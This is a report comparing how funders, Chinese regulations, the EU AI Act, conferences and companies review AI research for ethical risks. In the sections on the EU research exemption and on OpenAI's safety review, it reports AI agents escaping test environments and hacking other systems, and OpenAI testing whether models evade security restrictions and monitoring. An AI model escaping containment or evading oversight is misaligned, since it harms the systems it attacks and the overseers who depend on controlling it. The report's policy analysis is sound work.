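Gardner and colleagues wanted funders to require a separate statement from applicants with AI projects. They wrote that existing ethics requirements covered matters such as privacy and diversity, but not problems specific to AI, such as whether anyone can explain a system's decisions. Two of the group were from the Health Foundation, a British charity that gives grants. The EU was introducing its AI questions at about the same time.

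Their model was the Gender Equality Statement used by two British research funds, together worth more than £2.2 billion. Applicants had up to 3,500 characters to explain how their project would help reduce gender inequality. The funders could reject a proposal if it would make inequality worse or if the applicants had given the subject too little thought.

Under the AI version, applicants would justify using AI at all. They would also describe the origin and quality of their data, their tests for bias, the expected gains and losses for different groups, and the long-term consequences. They would have to make the system's decisions explainable or fully justify not doing so.

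Gardner and colleagues describe a bias that these questions might catch. An American algorithm, used on more than 200 million people, was meant to identify patients who needed extra care, and it measured need by the cost of a patient's past treatment. Because less money had been spent on Black patients than on equally sick white patients, the algorithm cut the number of Black patients selected for extra care by more than half. If the developers had submitted such a statement with a grant application, they would have had to explain how they would test for this kind of bias.

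The sample wording lets a funder reject an application that has no statement or that would lead to an unfair outcome for different groups. A surveillance system that worked equally well on everybody might be oppressive, yet the funder would have neither reason to reject it.

Gardner and colleagues expected a small change in procedure to have a large effect, and compared it to orchestras' switch to auditions behind a screen, after which they hired more women. The comparison is not very convincing, because a screen hides a candidate's sex whatever the judges' attitudes, while an ethics statement works only if applicants think seriously about it or someone checks what they have written.

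For this reason the group also proposed Trustworthy AI boards, either within one funder or shared by several. A board could advise on applications, help monitor projects and give staff a safe way to report concerns. Gardner and colleagues recognised that boards would be expensive and that funders might adopt only the statement. They also accepted that the statement could become "ethics-washing", and that some applicants might go to funders that did not require a statement.

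They suggested comparing the projects a funder supported before and after it introduced the statement. Such a study would provide the baseline that Stanford's evaluation of the ESR lacked.

### Rules set by research institutions

A research institution can require ethics review before its staff apply to any funder, as the Institute of Science and Technology Austria (ISTA) does. ISTA's *Ethics in Grants* requires researchers to submit an ethics monitoring form before any grant or fellowship application. It lists developing or using AI and the possible misuse of results among the factors that make ethics especially relevant.

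This closes one of the gaps in Stanford's approach, since an ISTA researcher cannot avoid the form by choosing a different funder. But the institute says its ethics officer and committee assess projects and give advice, and does not mention a power to block an application.

Stanford has encouraged others to learn from the ESR. Its *Embedding Ethics in Learning and Innovation* reports that several major technology companies were using the ESR as a model, other parts of the university were exploring it, and the European Commission's ethics service was working with Stanford to learn more about it. Stanford does not name the companies, so outsiders cannot tell whether their versions are compulsory or whether anyone can stop a project.

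### Funders and institutions compared

| Organisation | Coverage | Does societal harm count? | Power to refuse or set conditions | Latest known position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Union (Horizon Europe) | Proposals in line for funding, in all fields, with extra questions on AI | Yes, from intended and plausible alternative uses | Can set binding conditions; can refuse after a second assessment | In use in 2026; successor programme under negotiation |
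| Eureka (Eurostars) | International projects by innovative small companies | Yes; misuse and environmental impact are among the listed issues | Applicants' commitments can become binding | Guide current in 2026 |
| Stanford HAI | AI seed grants | Yes; this is the ESR's main purpose | ESR recommends; HAI decides | Required in the 2026 seed round |
| National Science Foundation | Proposals across the sciences | Congress told it to include social and safety considerations | Already decides which proposals to fund | Public comments closed in November 2024 |
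| UK Research and Innovation | Proposals to the funder | Ethical issues count; no specific AI questions reported | Can reject on ethical grounds | As UIDP described it in 2024 |
| ISTA | All grant and fellowship applications by its researchers | Possible misuse of results counts | Gives advice; no power to refuse stated | Form mandatory before application |
| Trustworthy AI Statement | Grants for AI projects | Yes, especially unfairness to particular groups | Funder could reject | Proposed by Gardner and colleagues in 2021 |

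## The case for review required by law, and China's rules

These funders cannot require ethics review from a company that pays for its own research, but a law can apply to research whoever pays for it. This is the main argument for making ethics review a legal duty, as China has done.

Courts can also punish people who evade review. In 2018 the Chinese biophysicist He Jiankui announced the birth of twins whose genes he had edited when they were embryos. A court in Shenzhen found that his team had forged ethics review documents, and in December 2019 it sentenced him to three years in prison and fined him 3 million yuan for practising medicine illegally. The threat of prosecution did not stop the experiment, but a university or funder could have done little more than dismiss him or withdraw its money.

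Another argument is that voluntary review puts a company at a competitive disadvantage. The company accepts delays that its rivals avoid, and its managers may drop the review when a rival gets ahead. If the law requires every company in the country to do the same review, none falls behind its domestic rivals by doing it.

A legal requirement for ethics review also has weaknesses. Someone has to enforce it, and the government that writes the law decides what counts as harm.

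### China's two sets of measures

China's general rules took effect on 1 December 2023. Ten bodies issued them, including the science ministry, the Chinese Academy of Sciences and a committee of the Central Military Commission. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University published an English translation, *(Trial) Measures for Science and Technology Ethics Reviews*, in 2025. The rules require review of research on people and animals, and of work that involves neither but may pose ethical risks to life and health, the environment, public order or sustainable development. This last category includes AI projects that have no human subjects in the American sense.

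In spring 2026 ten government departments, led by the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, added detailed measures for AI. The 2023 measures still apply to anything the AI measures don't cover. Both sets are in force, although they are labelled "trial".

Sources give three dates for the AI measures, and each marks a different event. The departments issued the document on 20 March, according to the Chinese text reprinted by the Institute of Physics in Beijing. Digital Policy Alert's *Ministry of Industry and Information Technology adopted trial measures for ethical review* gives the same date and lists 7 August 2025 as the start of consultation on the draft. The ministry released the final version on 2 April, the date on the notice that the blog B2fxxx (2026) reproduced in machine translation. It announced the measures to the press on 3 April, according to Xinhua's *China issues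 guideline for AI ethics governance* (2026). The measures took effect on the day of issue, 13 days before the ministry released them.

The AI measures cover research and development within mainland China that may pose risks to human dignity, public order, life and health, the environment or sustainable development. A project's leader first assesses whether it poses such risks, using a method set by the organisation's ethics committee, and must apply for review if it does. As in Germany, the system relies a good deal on researchers recognising problems in their own work, but in China starting a project without the required approval is a violation.

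The stress detector trained on public video clips would probably need approval in China, although it would not need review under the Common Rule. The general measures cover research that uses personal information and contain no exemption for material people have posted publicly. Local rules can go further, as in Chongqing, where guidance issued by the science and technology bureau in December 2024 lists the management, development, supply and use of AI among the activities that need review.

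### Who must set up a committee

Article 9 of the AI measures refers back to Article 4 of the 2023 measures, which requires an organisation to set up a committee only if its research involves "sensitive" areas of ethics. Others may set one up if they need it. Neither set of measures defines "sensitive", so a company making software to sort warehouse stock could reasonably conclude that it needs no committee, while one making an AI companion for teenagers probably could not. Geopolitechs' *China Issues New Rules on AI Ethics Review and Support*, which includes an unofficial translation, overstates the duty by describing it as applying to all universities, research institutions and companies engaged in AI development.

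A committee must have at least seven members, including specialists in the relevant science, people with backgrounds in ethics and law, both men and women, and members from other organisations. An AI committee also needs experts in AI technology and its applications. At least five members must attend a meeting. SESEC's *China Issues New Regulations on AI Ethics Review for Responsible Development*, written for European standards bodies, wrongly gives five as the typical minimum size of a committee.

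An organisation that has no committee, or whose committee cannot review the project adequately, must take the project to a service centre. Local authorities and national ministries can establish these centres at existing institutions. The centres need full-time staff who can review AI projects, and they also offer training and advice. A centre may not carry out both the first review and the expert re-examination of the same project. Researchers without an employer must also use a centre, so the rules cover independent programmers whom no funder or university could require to seek review.

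### From application to decision

The project leader submits a plan that describes the algorithm, the sources of data and money, the testing methods, the expected product and its likely users. The application must also assess the risks of using the technology as intended, and explain how the team will monitor and control those risks and respond to an emergency. The applicant signs a promise to follow the rules on ethics and research integrity.

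Article 15 of the AI measures lists six matters for reviewers to focus on:

- **Human well-being:** whether the project has scientific and social value, and whether its benefits justify its risks.
- **Fairness:** whether the choice of training data and the design of the system are reasonable, and whether the team has taken steps against bias, discrimination and the use of algorithms to squeeze workers or customers.
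- **Control and reliability:** whether the system can cope with unusual conditions and interference, and whether users can direct it and intervene.
- **Transparency:** whether the team reasonably discloses the system's purpose, logic and risks, and makes its results easier to explain.
- **Accountability:** whether logs record enough about the data, model and system to trace what happened, and whether the staff are qualified.
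- **Privacy:** whether the team adequately protects personal data at every stage.

Unlike an American IRB, a Chinese committee has to consider the effects of the finished product, at least when it is used as expected. The AI measures do not mention misuse by outsiders separately, but a committee could consider it under the requirement to assess the risks of a planned application.

At least five members must attend the meeting, and two thirds of those present must agree on a decision, which means four if only five attend. Advisers may speak but not vote. The committee can approve the project, require changes and a further review, or refuse it with reasons. Geopolitechs translates the second option as "approval after modification", but in the Chinese text of the AI measures the revised project goes back for review.

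An applicant who objects to a decision has three working days to appeal, and the measures allow an appeal only to the same committee or centre. If the grounds are good enough, the reviewers must decide again within seven working days.

Two committee members can review a project by themselves if its risks are no greater than those of daily life, or if the team wants to make a small change to an approved plan. They must send it to a full meeting if they disagree, have doubts or reach a negative conclusion. Organisations working on the same project may accept one another's reviews.

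The time limits depend on whether the project is on the government's list for expert re-examination:

| Stage | Other projects | Listed projects |
|---|---|---|
| First review | 30 days, longer in complex cases | 30 days, longer in complex cases |
| Expert re-examination | None | Another 30 days |
| Follow-up reviews | At least every 12 months | At least every 6 months |
| Review in a public emergency | 72 hours | 72 hours, including 36 for the first review |
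| Entry in the national register | The committee | The committee and the project |

Project leaders must report any change in risk between follow-up reviews, and the committee can suspend or end a project it has approved.

### Expert re-examination

Three kinds of AI work need a second review, which the government organises:

- developing systems that combine humans and machines and strongly affect people's behaviour, emotions or health
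- developing algorithms, applications and systems that can influence public opinion, mobilise people or shape social attitudes
- developing highly autonomous decision-making systems for situations that involve risks to safety or health

The entries on this 2026 list are almost identical to some of the seven in the 2023 measures, which also covered work such as changing the genes of human embryos and putting human stem cells into animal embryos. Companies developing these kinds of AI have therefore needed a second review since December 2023, unless they qualified for a waiver.

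Companies owned by the central government, and universities and institutes attached to national bodies, apply to the relevant ministry. Everyone else applies to a provincial department. The panel has at least five leading specialists in the field, as well as experts in areas such as ethics and law. Panel members may not re-examine a project that their own committee reviewed. Two thirds of all panel members must agree. The original committee then makes the final decision based on the panel's opinion.

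The panel checks whether the first review was lawful and reasonable, and in doing so must consider "the actual situation of China's S&T development" (CSET's translation of the 2023 measures). This gives panellists a reason to be lenient towards technology the government wants, though that reason need not be decisive.

Some of the research that most worries Western critics is not clearly on the list. Software that identifies people by how they walk observes behaviour but does not necessarily influence it, and software that designs poisons does not make autonomous decisions about anyone's safety. Research on either would probably need ordinary committee review, but it would not automatically go to outside experts.

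### A model that can sway public opinion

Suppose a private company in Zhejiang province runs a news app and wants to train a model that rewrites headlines about public issues and learns from readers' reactions which wording changes their minds. The company plans to sell the model to organisations that run health campaigns.

The measures cover the project because it could affect public order. A company doing such sensitive work must have a committee. In its application, the company explains how the algorithm works, how it will obtain the readers' reactions and who will buy the product. It also has to consider what would happen if a campaign spread a false health claim, and how it would detect and stop such a campaign.

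The committee might ask whether the model works by frightening elderly readers, whether an editor can overrule it and whether readers will know that software wrote the headline. It might also ask for logs that link each headline to the version of the model that produced it. Suppose the committee approves the plan after 30 days. Because the model can influence public opinion, the company then applies to the provincial department, whose panel has another 30 days. If the panel and then the committee approve, the company must enter the project in the national register within 30 days, undergo a follow-up review every six months and report on the project by 31 March each year. The approvals take about two months if nobody asks for changes or more time.

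Under Article 26, the company may be able to avoid the second review, an expert re-examination, if another registration, filing or approval scheme already covers the work and includes compliance with ethical requirements. The article mentions the rules on generative AI services, recommendation algorithms and "deep synthesis", the Chinese term for technology that generates or alters text, images, audio and video. The exemption covers only the re-examination, so the company would still need its own committee's approval.

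If the company turned the model into a public chatbot that could influence opinion or mobilise people, the service would go through a filing procedure run by the internet regulator. According to the Chinese news site TMTPost (2026), 988 generative AI services had completed this procedure by 30 June 2026. Cheng (2026) reported in Beijing News that another 124 did so in July and August, bringing the total to 1,112. Filing applies to almost the same kind of AI as the second entry on the re-examination list, so the waiver could remove much of that entry's effect.

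The waiver applies only if the other scheme includes ethical requirements, and the AI measures do not say who decides whether it does. Companies also usually file when a service is nearly ready for the public, well after the research. A model that the company never offers to the Chinese public would not need filing, so it would still need the second review. A chatbot with millions of users could therefore get less outside scrutiny at the research stage than a tool sold to a few campaigners.

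Geopolitechs also says the measures require companies to submit proof of ethics review when they file an algorithm. No article in the measures requires this, though a regulator could ask for such proof under other rules.

### The first months of the AI measures

On 9 May 2026 the ministry announced a trial of the system in provinces that host national pilot zones for AI. Xinhua's *China launches pilot program for AI ethics review, services* (2026) linked the trial to growing concern about discrimination by algorithms and emotional dependence on AI. *China to start pilot AI-ethics review across key industries in June* (2026), from the trade publication MLex, described the trial as requiring companies and research institutions to carry out reviews.

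The trial ran from 1 June to 30 November. Each province was to nominate one or two cities, according to SESEC's *MIIT Launched Pilot Program for AI Ethics Review*. The cities would help organisations set up committees, establish review centres and test the procedures on real projects. Provincial authorities had to carry out at least three expert reviews of high-risk work and use the results to help update the list. The programme was also meant to produce more than five technical standards and a database of cases.

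The ministry planned to monitor progress monthly. Cities that did well would get publicity, favourable policies and funding. These rewards may encourage local officials to build the system quickly, but also give them a reason to report success. Three expert reviews would be enough to test the paperwork, but too few to show whether the reviewers can reliably recognise a dangerous project.

On 26 August the ministry said that several cities were carrying out reviews, according to the Beijing News. The ministry does not seem to have published results since the trial ended. There are also no public figures on how many AI committees organisations have registered, how many service centres have opened, how many projects reviewers have refused or whether anyone has been punished. The government should eventually have some of this information, because organisations must register their committees and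 report on them each year.

A few organisations have announced new committees. The social media company Soul App set one up in June, according to the Shanghai news outlet The Paper (2026). In July the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences opened an ethics review committee for academic work and issued trial rules on using AI in research, Xinhua reported. These announcements show that organisations are responding to official policy, but they don't show that the committees have changed any project.

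Researchers are also trying to automate part of ethics review. Fudan University's *Ethics Review Agent System "Mirror" 2.0 Debuts at WAIC 2026* (2026) announced a new version of a system of AI agents for this purpose. The AI measures encourage such tools, which might help a small company prepare an application. But if a committee relied too heavily on AI to judge AI, its members might miss whatever the software missed.

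### Objections to the Chinese system

In most cases, a company's own committee decides whether the company's research may go ahead. The company also pays for the committee and, under the 2023 measures, is mainly responsible for investigating its own violations. Supporters can reply that American IRBs are also part of the institutions they oversee, and that Chinese committees must include members from other organisations and be able to work independently.

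That safeguard may be weaker than it looks, because the AI measures require different professions at a meeting, such as AI, ethics and law, but do not clearly require anyone from outside the company. A meeting of five employees could apparently approve a project. Listed work does get outside scrutiny, unless the waiver applies, and so do projects reviewed by service centres, although the centres may come to depend on the companies that bring them business.

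Ethics committees also vary in ability, according to Liu Junrong, an ethicist at Guangzhou Medical University. He told China Science Daily that they needed members or independent advisers who understood new technologies (Zhang, 2026). He was discussing medicine, where committees have much more experience than most AI companies do.

A different objection is political. CSET's introduction to the 2025 draft of the *(Trial) Measures for Artificial Intelligence Technology Ethics Management Services* says reviewers confirm that technology does not endanger lives or "undermine the Communist Party-led social order". The six criteria in the final version do not mention the party, but CSET's interpretation is reasonable because the measures cover risks to "public order" and require compliance with the constitution, which calls the party's leadership the defining feature of Chinese socialism.

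The list for expert re-examination raises the same concern. Software that floods social media with false stories and software that helps workers organise a strike can both mobilise people, and a panel answerable to the government may see both as dangerous. This is a serious drawback of letting the state define harm, but another country could require review by law while naming the harms more narrowly and letting applicants appeal to a court.

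The penalties are also weaker than a legal duty might suggest. The AI measures contain no separate penalties, as SESEC points out. They refer to China's laws on cybersecurity, data security, personal information and scientific progress. The personal information law allows very large fines, but for misusing personal data, and a company can skip an ethics review without doing that.

The scientific progress law is more relevant. It lets authorities order corrections, end a project, recover public money and confiscate unlawful gains. In serious cases, they can also temporarily bar offenders from publicly funded research. These sanctions could badly hurt a university. The legal duty also covers private research, but a company that uses its own money and has not yet earned anything from the project has less to lose. An order to stop could still be expensive for the company.

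Under China's 2023 measures, it is a violation to forge an approval, start work without one or go beyond an approved plan. Violators may face civil or criminal liability if their conduct causes damage or amounts to a crime. How much this deters violations will depend on whether officials use these powers against a large AI company.

The vague criteria make enforcement harder. A committee that has to judge whether a model contributes to "human well-being" could justify almost any decision. At the founding meeting of China's first national society for science and technology ethics in November 2026, the economist Jiang Xiaojuan argued that the field had plenty of agreement but too little action. She said ethical principles are hard to apply because they lack specific measures of success, according to Science and Technology Daily.

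Defenders see the AI measures as a practical step. Wei Yiming, an industry and technology expert quoted in *Guideline Released for Trustworthy AI* (Yao, 2026), called them an "extension, refinement and improvement" of China's existing system. The measures address some complaints about ethics review by setting deadlines for reviewers, giving low-risk work a quicker procedure, and letting small companies use a service centre instead of setting up their own committees. The technical standards that cities are developing may also make the criteria more specific.

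### The EU's exemption for research

The European Union's AI Act is also binding law, but it exempts most research. Article 2 exempts systems and models developed and used solely for scientific research and development. It also exempts "any research, testing or development activity" before a system or model reaches the market or enters service, except for testing in real-world conditions. Lawmakers wanted to respect the freedom of science and avoid discouraging innovation.

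A European company could therefore develop the headline model without asking anyone for approval under the Act. It would have to go through ethics checks if it applied for an EU grant, but it could avoid them by using its own money. Most of its duties under the Act would begin when it released the model or put it to use. By then, a Chinese company should already have been through one or two reviews.

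The scope of this exemption became controversial in 2026, after AI agents at Anthropic and OpenAI got out of test environments and hacked other systems. In October The Next Web reported that the European Commission had asked both companies how they contained and tested their models. Some lawyers argued that the Act did not cover such tests because of the research exemption. On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies, possibly before the end of the month.

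Both sides could find support in the wording of the Act. The companies could argue that they were testing models before release, which the exemption covers. The exception for real-world testing may not help the Commission, because the Act defines such testing as a temporary trial of a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory. An agent that escapes from a closed test is outside the laboratory, but nobody intended it to leave.

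However, Article 55 requires providers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks that may come from developing the models, as well as from selling or using them. The duty to address risks from development would mean little if the Act exempted everything before release. The Commission could also argue that a company has put a system into service once its own staff use it for ordinary work, although the Act's definition only covers use in the EU.

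If the Commission won on every point, the companies would have to assess certain risks and answer to a regulator, but they could still begin research without approval from an outside ethics committee.

### Proposals for other countries

*A Review-Based Regulatory Framework for AI*, by Antonio Llopis, Gregory Prastacos and Nicholas Vonortas, proposes a legal system for AI built around expert review boards (Legal Theory Blog, *Llopis, Prastacos & Vonortas on Review Boards for AI*, 2026). They argue that governments cannot list all the risks of AI in advance, and that medicine faced the same problem in the twentieth century and responded with boards that applied general ethical principles and learned from earlier cases. They think this is why medicine's review system could deal with CRISPR gene editing, which nobody had foreseen when the system began.

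Under their plan, the EU would keep the AI Act's risk levels, but expert boards would assign systems to them case by case instead of relying on fixed legal categories. The boards' decisions would set precedents. If a board judged that an AI companion created dangerous emotional dependence, for example, later boards could treat similar products the same way without waiting for lawmakers to amend the Act.

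Llopis and his co-authors also introduce the "object of research", a counterpart to the human subject. It includes an AI system's direct users, other people the system acts on, and whole populations affected by its widespread use. They argue that without this change, the Belmont Report's principles of respect, beneficence and justice do not fit the people AI affects. The concept is broader than Metcalf and Crawford's "data subject", since it would cover a man arrested after a faulty face match even if the researchers had never used his picture.

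A system of precedent needs published reasons and some way to settle conflicts between boards, so the proposal would have to depart from existing ethics committees. American IRBs do not usually publish their decisions, and one board's decision does not bind another, so two universities can treat the same study differently. Companies may resist publishing details of unreleased products. CRISPR is a mixed example, since He Jiankui's experiment went ahead on forged documents, although he was working under Chinese rules.

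The other model for the proposal is American drug regulation, which does cover privately funded work. Before testing a new drug on people, a company must notify the Food and Drug Administration, wait 30 days in case the agency objects, and get an IRB's approval. Before selling the drug, the company must show that it is safe and effective. A drug company names the disease it intends to treat, so the agency can judge the evidence for that use, but the developer of a general-purpose AI model often cannot say what most customers will do with it.

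If the boards operated under the existing AI Act, its research exemption would probably limit them too. They could classify a product more flexibly, but lawmakers would have to change Article 2 before a board could review the research that led to it.

Other American proposals concentrate on release. In "An FDA for Algorithms" (2017), the lawyer Andrew Tutt proposed a federal agency that could keep certain algorithms off the market until their makers had shown them to be safe and effective. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, would require developers of the most advanced systems to join a government testing programme before deployment. The bill would fine violators at least $1 million a day, a much clearer threat to a private company than anything in China's AI measures. However, a team could finish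 its research before either system applied.

WHO's suggestion of compulsory committee review for non-anonymised health data is narrower, but the review would happen earlier in a project. A company would need approval before starting a project using such data, even if it funded the work itself. It could still train a stress detector on public cooking videos without approval, unless the law also treated the model's inferences about people's health as health data.

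## The case for review by conferences and companies

AI researchers understand their field better than most legislators or university ethics committees do. Some supporters of ethics review would therefore rely on the conferences that publish AI research and the companies that employ many of the researchers. Prunkl and colleagues describe review by conferences as "governance from within".

Conferences and companies can also move fast. Conference chairs can rewrite their rules every year, whereas the US government took more than 14 months to replace its policy on dangerous biology. They have leverage too, because an AI researcher's career depends heavily on publishing at a handful of conferences, and a company can tell its staff to stop a project. Conference rules can cover some research that companies fund themselves, which public funders' rules cannot. About 39% of the papers NeurIPS accepted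 in 2020 had at least one author from a company, according to *AI Ethics Statements* (Ashurst, Hine and colleagues, 2021).

### What NeurIPS requires

In 2020 NeurIPS began requiring every paper to include a broader impact statement, a passage on the good and bad effects the work might have on society. The statement did not count towards the page limit, and researchers could write that it did not apply if their paper was very theoretical.

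Reviewers could also flag a paper for ethical concerns, and the conference passed flagged papers with strong technical reviews to a group of ethics advisers. The advisers received only 13 of more than 9,000 submissions. Prunkl and colleagues report that NeurIPS rejected four of them and accepted seven on condition that the authors revised the statement or removed problematic data.

Authors had reason to be confused about whether their broader impact statements could lead to rejection. Nanayakkara, Hullman and Diakopoulos (2021), in *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements*, point out that NeurIPS said on one official page that it would not reject a paper solely because of its statement, and on another that it might reject papers on ethical grounds. The two rules are compatible, since a harmful project can have a well-written statement, but NeurIPS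 did not explain this.

A year later the chairs replaced the statement with a checklist, after authors asked for more guidance and more flexibility. One question was "Did you discuss any potential negative societal impacts of your work?" Authors could put the discussion anywhere in the paper, but it now counted towards the page limit. NeurIPS added a page to make up for this, though authors could fill it with something else. *Governing AI Research Through Peer Review* (Nishi, Laprevotte and colleagues, 2026) reports that the 2021 ethics review led to several conditional acceptances and one rejection.

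By 2025, NeurIPS was rejecting papers without review if they lacked a checklist. The checklist's questions covered the conference's code of ethics, effects on society, safeguards for releasing risky models or data, and ethics committee approval for research on people. Authors could answer "no" if they gave a good reason. The checklist was still in use in 2026.

The checklist may have improved reporting. In McKee's count, papers with human data mentioned an independent ethics review more than five times as often at NeurIPS as at AAAI. But the two conferences may also attract different kinds of studies.

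### Other conferences

The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) went back to something like the original NeurIPS rule. In 2025 it required an impact statement in every paper, but authors could meet the requirement by copying a stock sentence it supplied, which said that their work had many potential consequences for society, "none which we feel must be specifically highlighted here". ICML warned that the sentence would be visible if a reviewer later flagged the paper, which gave authors with risky work some reason to write more.

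The International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) encourages authors to write an ethics statement but does not require one. Its reviewers can tick a box to flag a paper for ethics review. Nishi and colleagues counted 2,498 flagged submissions between 2022 and 2026, or about 5% of those they collected. The number flagged each year rose from 107 to 1,100, partly because the conference grew several times larger.

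Some computer networking conferences, including SIGCOMM, have stricter rules for research on users or their data. They require prior IRB approval and may then make their own ethical assessment, though Prunkl and colleagues say they rarely reject a paper on these grounds. In 2015, SIGCOMM considered a study of internet censorship that used the browsers of thousands of people around the world, without their knowledge, to test which websites they could reach. After long debate, the programme committee published the paper with a statement at the top about its ethical problems. Researchers in the field had not yet agreed on what was acceptable.

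### What authors wrote in their statements

NeurIPS required statements about harm for one year, which produced a large body of evidence on how AI researchers respond to such a requirement. Ashurst and colleagues analysed the statements in all 1,898 accepted papers. The statements averaged 169 words, and about 10% of authors effectively opted out, for instance by writing "Not applicable". The opt-out rate was 25% for theory papers and 2% for applied ones.

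Among applied fields, statements in health papers averaged 265 words, while those in papers on computer vision, which produces face recognition and many other surveillance tools, averaged 166. The longest statement, at 4,337 words, was in OpenAI's paper on GPT-3, an early large language model. It discussed misuse, fairness and energy use in detail, and some of the paper's authors worked mainly on analysing such problems. This supports the view that a company can examine its own work closely when it assigns staff to do so.

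Authors used words such as "positive" somewhat more often than words such as "negative". Ashurst and colleagues call this a crude measure, since an author can describe a benefit without using any such word. But Nanayakkara and colleagues, who read 300 of the statements closely, also found that some authors discussed only benefits. Others named a broad area their work might affect without explaining how, or said the consequences were hard to discuss because they depended on the application.

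Bias came up in 24% of the 300 statements, robustness and reliability in 21%, and privacy in 19%. Only 10% discussed the environment and 6% jobs. Authors often wrote about technical failures, such as the effects of a model's assumptions being wrong. These warnings are useful, but they don't cover the harm a model can do when it works well, as in surveillance.

Ashurst and colleagues cite a survey of only 50 respondents by Grace Abuhamad and Claudel Rheault, in which the vast majority of authors had spent less than two hours on their statement and nearly half had spent less than one. But 16% of respondents had asked someone else for help, and some who supported the requirement thought the most valuable part was having to think about the question.

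In *Examining Responsibility and Deliberation in AI Impact Statements and Ethics Reviews* (2022), Liu, Nanayakkara and colleagues analysed 231 impact statements and all the public ethics reviews from the next year's NeurIPS conference. The statements differed on how far authors could foresee or reduce harm, and on who was responsible for doing so. The ethics reviewers' recommendations included adding or removing material in a paper, which an author can do without changing the research.

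Ashurst and colleagues blame much of the weak response on incentives. NeurIPS made the statement compulsory but set no standard for it, so an author gained little by writing a good one. Authors also had little official guidance, and many had learned from grant applications that "broader impact" meant benefits. One year was too short to show what the requirement could have achieved with better guidance.

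### Does review at publication come too late?

By the time authors submit a paper, they have usually chosen the problem, gathered the data, built the system and run most of the experiments. Many have also posted the paper and its code online. If a conference then rejects a method for identifying people by their walk, anyone can still download it. Reviews by funders and IRBs happen much earlier.

Supporters reply that review affects what the researcher does next. A researcher who knows reviewers will ask about consent may get it for the next dataset. Prunkl and colleagues hoped impact statements might in time produce a generation of researchers who choose their projects with society in mind. They also thought conferences could bring possible harms to policymakers' attention sooner.

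Nishi and colleagues tested part of this reply by looking at what researchers do after a conference flags and turns down their paper. They took the 1,857 flagged ICLR papers that the conference had rejected or the authors had withdrawn, and searched for later versions. By reading the likely matches, they confirmed 446 resubmissions. They then compared each concern with the corresponding part of the new version:

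| What changed after the ethics flag | Resubmissions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing visible relating to the concern | 217 | 49% |
| Mainly the wording, such as a longer discussion of harms | 153 | 34% |
| The methods, the procedures or both | 76 | 17% |

The 76 teams made real improvements, such as removing information that identified people, restricting access to data, adding safety tests or getting IRB approval. Comparing two versions of a paper cannot show why a team changed it, so some might have made these improvements without review.

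The researchers then read the full review histories of 25 papers. Authors often made concessions while reviewers could still raise their scores, then left those concessions out of the next version. In most cases, only one of three to five reviewers had raised the ethical concern. The reviewers at the next conference might not notice it, and nobody would tell them about it.

Three authors agreed to interviews. One described peer review as "really about an editorial process", and another compared it to a coin flip. Three people are too few to represent the field, but their comments are consistent with the figures.

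The study may underestimate the influence of ethics flags. It could not count authors who abandoned a project because of a flag, and it left out flagged papers that ICLR accepted, perhaps after changes. It also followed the same project from one conference to the next, but a researcher who does not change a finished paper might still plan the next one differently, or avoid ethical problems by reading the checklist before collecting any data. The study therefore casts doubt on whether flags improve the research under review, but does not settle whether they improve later projects, which nobody seems to have measured.

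Nishi and colleagues suggest three remedies. First, authors would have to tell the next conference they submit to, in confidence, about any earlier ethics flag and how they had responded. An independent ethics reviewer could then check the problem without revealing the old reviews to the new panel. Second, conferences could match reviewers more closely to a paper's subject, since authors may ignore criticism that they regard as a misunderstanding. Third, conferences could require a short, early ethics submission before accepting the full paper. This would make a conference more like a funder, though it would have no money to offer. It would also require researchers to decide where to publish before they knew whether their results were worth publishing.

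### Microsoft and Google DeepMind

A company can review research before it starts, including projects it never intends to publish. Microsoft Research's Ethics Review Program, which began in 2013, reviews studies that involve people or data about them and considers the studies' possible effects on society. Microsoft registered the program's committee with the US government as an IRB, so it must include at least one member from outside the company and can refuse a project. But most of Microsoft's research has no federal funding, so the committee's power over that work comes from company policy. Like a university IRB, the committee may never see a project that uses no data about people. Microsoft researchers were still citing the committee's approvals in papers published in 2025.

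DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory in London, has had an Institutional Review Committee since 2019. The company described it in *How our principles helped define AlphaFold's release* (2022), an account of publishing its system for predicting the shapes of proteins. The committee met every two weeks to assess projects, papers and collaborations, whether or not they involved human subjects. Its rotating members included machine learning researchers, ethicists, engineers, and specialists in safety, security and policy. It could suggest which research to "change or slow", but the account does not mention a power to forbid anything. Before releasing AlphaFold, DeepMind also consulted more than 30 outside experts on the risks and benefits.

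In 2023 Google merged DeepMind with another of its AI teams to form Google DeepMind. The merged company has since described a Responsibility and Safety Council, led by two of its executives, that does much the same job. The council assesses research against Google's AI principles, which Google can change whenever it likes. In February 2025 it dropped a pledge not to develop AI for weapons or for surveillance that violates international norms. Supporters count the freedom to update the rules as an advantage, but it also lets a company weaken them.

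Neither Microsoft nor Google DeepMind appears to publish how many projects its committee has refused or changed. Outsiders therefore know less about these committees than about Stanford's ESR, which reported supporting every proposal in its first year.

### OpenAI's safety review

On 18 November 2026, OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, set out a rule on safety reviews in *Managing frontier AI risk*, a document on how it handles its most advanced models. According to the Japanese news site Nihon Jiji Shimbun (2026), a model must pass a review before it moves from research to use by staff, and again before public release. Each review assesses both the model and its safeguards. OpenAI tightened its requirements after one of its research models broke out of a test environment in July.

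The main safeguards differ by stage:

| Stage | Where the model works | Main safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Research | In an environment cut off from the internet | Isolation and monitoring |
| Staff use | In employees' everyday work, with access to the internet, internal messages and the company's source code | Training the model to behave as intended, filters against misuse, monitoring |
| Public release | With customers | Training the model to behave as intended, filters against misuse, investigations after the event |

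Before staff can use a model in their everyday work, OpenAI tests whether the model tries to get around security restrictions and how easily people can monitor it. The company also adds filters to stop the model from helping with cyberattacks or biological weapons. OpenAI requires more tests before release, including some by outsiders for the most capable models.

Nihon Jiji Shimbun reports that OpenAI can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. An outside ethics committee that meets once a month could not act nearly that quickly.

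But OpenAI's rule requires a safety review of a model, not an ethics review of a project. The reviewers ask what the model can do, how it behaves and whether the safeguards will hold. An ethics reviewer would also ask who might lose from the model, whether the people affected had any say and whether the team should build it at all, but the model already exists by the time of OpenAI's first required review.

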